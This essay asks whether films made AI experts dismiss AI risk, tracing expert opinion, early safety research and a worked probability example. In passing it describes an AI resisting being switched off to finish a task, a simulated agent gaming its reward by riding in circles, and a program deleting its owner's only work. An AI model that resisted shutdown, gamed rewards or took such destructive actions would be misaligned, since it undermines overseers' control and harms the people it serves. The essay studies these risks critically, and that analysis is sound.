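Films about AI and AI itself changed at different times, so comparing their dates is a better way to test whether fiction made experts dismiss the risks than relying on people's memories. Hostile AI remained popular in cinemas after experts began to take the danger more seriously. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), in which an AI built to keep the peace decides to exterminate humanity, took about $459 million in the United States and Canada. That is about 54 million tickets at that year's average price, more than *Terminator 2* sold. If such films had been the main reason experts avoided the subject, we would expect them to have kept avoiding it.

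Experts' opinions shifted after AI systems improved. Programs began to recognise images well in 2012, and by the start of 2015 Selman saw a change among his colleagues. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and within a year the surveyed researchers had brought their forecast for human-level AI forward by 13 years. About 70% of researchers in the 2023 survey wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority, and DailyAI quotes the surveyors as saying the share who wanted "much more" had risen steeply since 2016. Differences between the samples may explain some of that rise.

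The order of events suggests that experts dismissed the risks mainly because AI systems were weak. But it also fits the explanation that they distrusted outsiders, because respected insiders such as Russell and Hinton began to give warnings during the same years. Bengio's experience helps separate the two explanations, because a trusted messenger was not enough to persuade him. In 2019 he encountered the argument from Russell, one of the most respected people in his field, and he says he understood it, but he changed his mind only when he saw what ChatGPT could do.

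The timing of changes in expert concern doesn't entirely rule out an effect from fiction. A constant influence can't explain a change in concern, but it could have kept concern lower throughout than it would otherwise have been. Testing this would require a similar group of experts who faced weak machines but had never seen the films, and no such group exists.

Molecular biology is the nearest comparison. Stories about scientists who create monsters are at least as old as *Frankenstein*, and *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe, was a success in 1971. Three years later, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, invoked Frankenstein in the public argument that followed, but biologists went on treating the danger as a scientific question. Selman pointed out that their experiments posed immediate risks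 to laboratory staff and the public, and that physical containment gave them a practical precaution. In 2009, AI researchers had no such immediate risks to address and no comparable precaution to take. The biologists had also raised the alarm themselves, whereas warnings about AI came from outsiders. The comparison therefore suggests that weak AI systems and distrust of outsiders explain experts' dismissal of the risks better than fiction does.

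### A ready-made label

Fiction may still have made warnings easier to dismiss. Deciding whether an argument about goals and incentives is sound can take days of reading, but a researcher can call it science fiction right away, and colleagues who have seen the same films will understand. This would have been especially tempting when machines were weak, because a researcher whose robot couldn't find the door had no pressing reason to do the reading.

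The label could also change what people thought the warning was about. Somebody who heard "Terminator" would expect a claim about hatred or consciousness, find it absurd, and never consider the claim about badly chosen goals. When Field asked experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one cited the idea that AI would "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell would all agree that the films are wrong about consciousness, so a reader who rejected the film scenario as their position would have misunderstood what they believed.

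The AAAI panel's description of loss of control as a popular anxiety is the best-documented example from the period of neglect, because it comes from an official report written at the time rather than from someone's memory. But nobody knows whether the panel would have reached a different conclusion if its report hadn't referred to science fiction.

The evidence is also hard to interpret because people often use "science fiction" to mean "not possible yet", with no film in mind. Futurism's *What is AI?*, for example, explains that people long thought of human-level AI as "science fiction, centuries or more away", which is a forecast. When Krueger heard colleagues call a worry science fiction, some may have meant that it resembled a film and others that it was a long way off. Only the first meaning is evidence that fiction led them to dismiss the worry.

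Bengio argues that calling something science fiction does not prove it impossible, because nuclear power and space travel were science fiction too until people built them.

### How much resemblance should count

Some people get their ideas from films, so a busy expert might reasonably trust a warning less if it resembles a film. How much less depends on how often sound and unsound warnings each resemble films. Nobody has counted, so the following figures are invented to show how the reasoning works.

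Suppose experts receive 1,000 warnings about various technologies, and 10% of them are sound. Of the sound warnings, 60% resemble a film, as do 80% of the unsound ones.

| | Resembles a film | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Unsound | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 warnings that resemble a film, 60 are sound, or about 8%. Learning that a warning resembles a film therefore lowers the chance that it is sound only from 10% to 8%. An expert who dismissed every such warning would have much less to read but would miss 60 of the 100 sound ones.

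The same figures give busy experts some support for putting off warnings that resemble a film, but little for never reading them. Among warnings that don't resemble a film, 40 out of 220 (18%) are sound. If all the dangers were equally serious, an expert with time to examine only a few warnings would do better to start with those. But some dangers are far more serious than others, so a warning about human extinction may deserve attention even if it has only an 8% chance of being sound, when a warning about a minor nuisance with an 18% chance does not.

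Other assumptions would justify much more suspicion. If only 10% of sound warnings resembled a film, but still 80% of unsound ones did, the chance that a warning resembling a film was sound would fall from 10% to about 1.4%. These figures might fit a danger that screenwriters invented and that spread among people who knew nothing else about the subject. They are less likely to fit loss of control, because Turing, Wiener and Good had all warned of it before *2001* was released. The film also drew on Good's advice, so some resemblance to a serious warning is unsurprising.

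The kind of resemblance also matters. A forecast that machines will hate people and build metal skeletons shares details with *The Terminator* that serve only the drama. The plot of *2001* resembles the forecast that a machine will resist being switched off because it has a task to finish, but that forecast follows from an argument anyone can check. Once an expert has checked the argument, the resemblance should hardly count, because it was only a rough guide to whether the argument would be good. In his essay on fictional evidence, Yudkowsky likewise treats a film as no reason to believe or reject a claim.

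### Whether waiting was reasonable

None of this would matter much if researchers could have done nothing about the risks. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, argued in 2015 that it was futile to seriously study the safety of human-level AI before anyone understood such AI. He compared it to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He did not object to raising awareness or exploring the possibilities.

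Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote Littman and reply that the many existing publications on AI safety contradict him. They also point out that AI is already in use, so the car exists in a simple form. The second reply is better, because a large number of papers doesn't show that their proposals will work on machines nobody has built. They also sort sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the sceptics are wrong.

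Littman's argument was stronger for the year 2000 than for 2015. A safety researcher in 2000 would probably have guessed wrong about which kind of AI would become powerful. Selman notes that many researchers had moved away from neural networks and that nobody had predicted their success. The researcher would naturally have chosen a planning program like NASA's Remote Agent, in which engineers could read each goal and rule. A safeguard for such a program might be useless in a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

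Even so, a few people did useful work. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published "The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)", which took from Asimov the question of how a program can carry out orders without doing harm. They proposed giving planning programs two extra kinds of instruction. One lists conditions the program must never disturb, and the other lists conditions it may disturb but must restore afterwards. A program told to free some disk space could not then delete the only copy of its owner's work. The paper is a clear case of researchers coming to a safety problem through fiction, though Etzioni later became a leading sceptic about superintelligence.

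Five years later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved a general version of the problem with the simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect rewards. Their solution gives every position a score, written Φ, which might be higher nearer the goal. Leaving aside the usual discount for later rewards, the extra reward for each move is

Φ(new position) − Φ(old position).

A bicycle that rides in a circle ends where it began, so its gains and losses cancel and it earns no extra reward. Ng and his colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best, and that no other form can guarantee this when the designer knows nothing else about the task. In 2000 Ng and Russell published methods for working out a person's goal from their behaviour, an idea Russell later used in his proposals for safe AI. Neither piece of work required the researchers to believe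 that AI might take over the world. Ng and Russell later took opposite sides in the argument about Mars.

Researchers could also have developed some of the later theory much earlier. Russell and his colleagues published the off-switch game in the 2010s, but it uses only probabilities and expected values, which economists had been using since the 1940s. Researchers could have worked out in 2000 why a machine that is uncertain about its owner's wishes has a reason not to disable its off switch, and any computer of the time could have done the calculation.

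In *What could we do about intelligence explosion* (2014), Daniel Dewey, who studied the intelligence explosion at Oxford, argued from climate science that part-time academic work can be critical early in a field's life and that simple models can stay useful for a long time. The history supports him. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, calculated by hand in 1896 how much warming extra carbon dioxide would cause. Guy Callendar, a steam engineer, collected temperature records in his spare time and argued in 1938 that the warming had begun. Neither could have designed a climate policy, but later scientists built on their work.

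It was therefore reasonable in 2000 to spend very little on the dangers of human-level AI. Leaving the subject almost entirely to people outside the field was harder to justify, since a handful of researchers working part-time would have cost next to nothing. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a similar choice in 1939. Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%, thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs several years earlier, and its resemblance to his own fears did not make him dismiss them.

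The weakness of AI systems was also only a temporary excuse. Researchers who had dismissed the danger because machines could not see or hear had reason to reconsider after 2012, when machines began to do both. Selman reported that many did, although he found no agreement about what to do next. He suggested building limits on behaviour into AI systems, with mathematical proofs where possible, or adding separate programs to monitor them. Others kept repeating a judgement they had made about older machines. Bengio was still doing so in 2019, three years after AlphaGo, even though he had read the argument for changing his mind.
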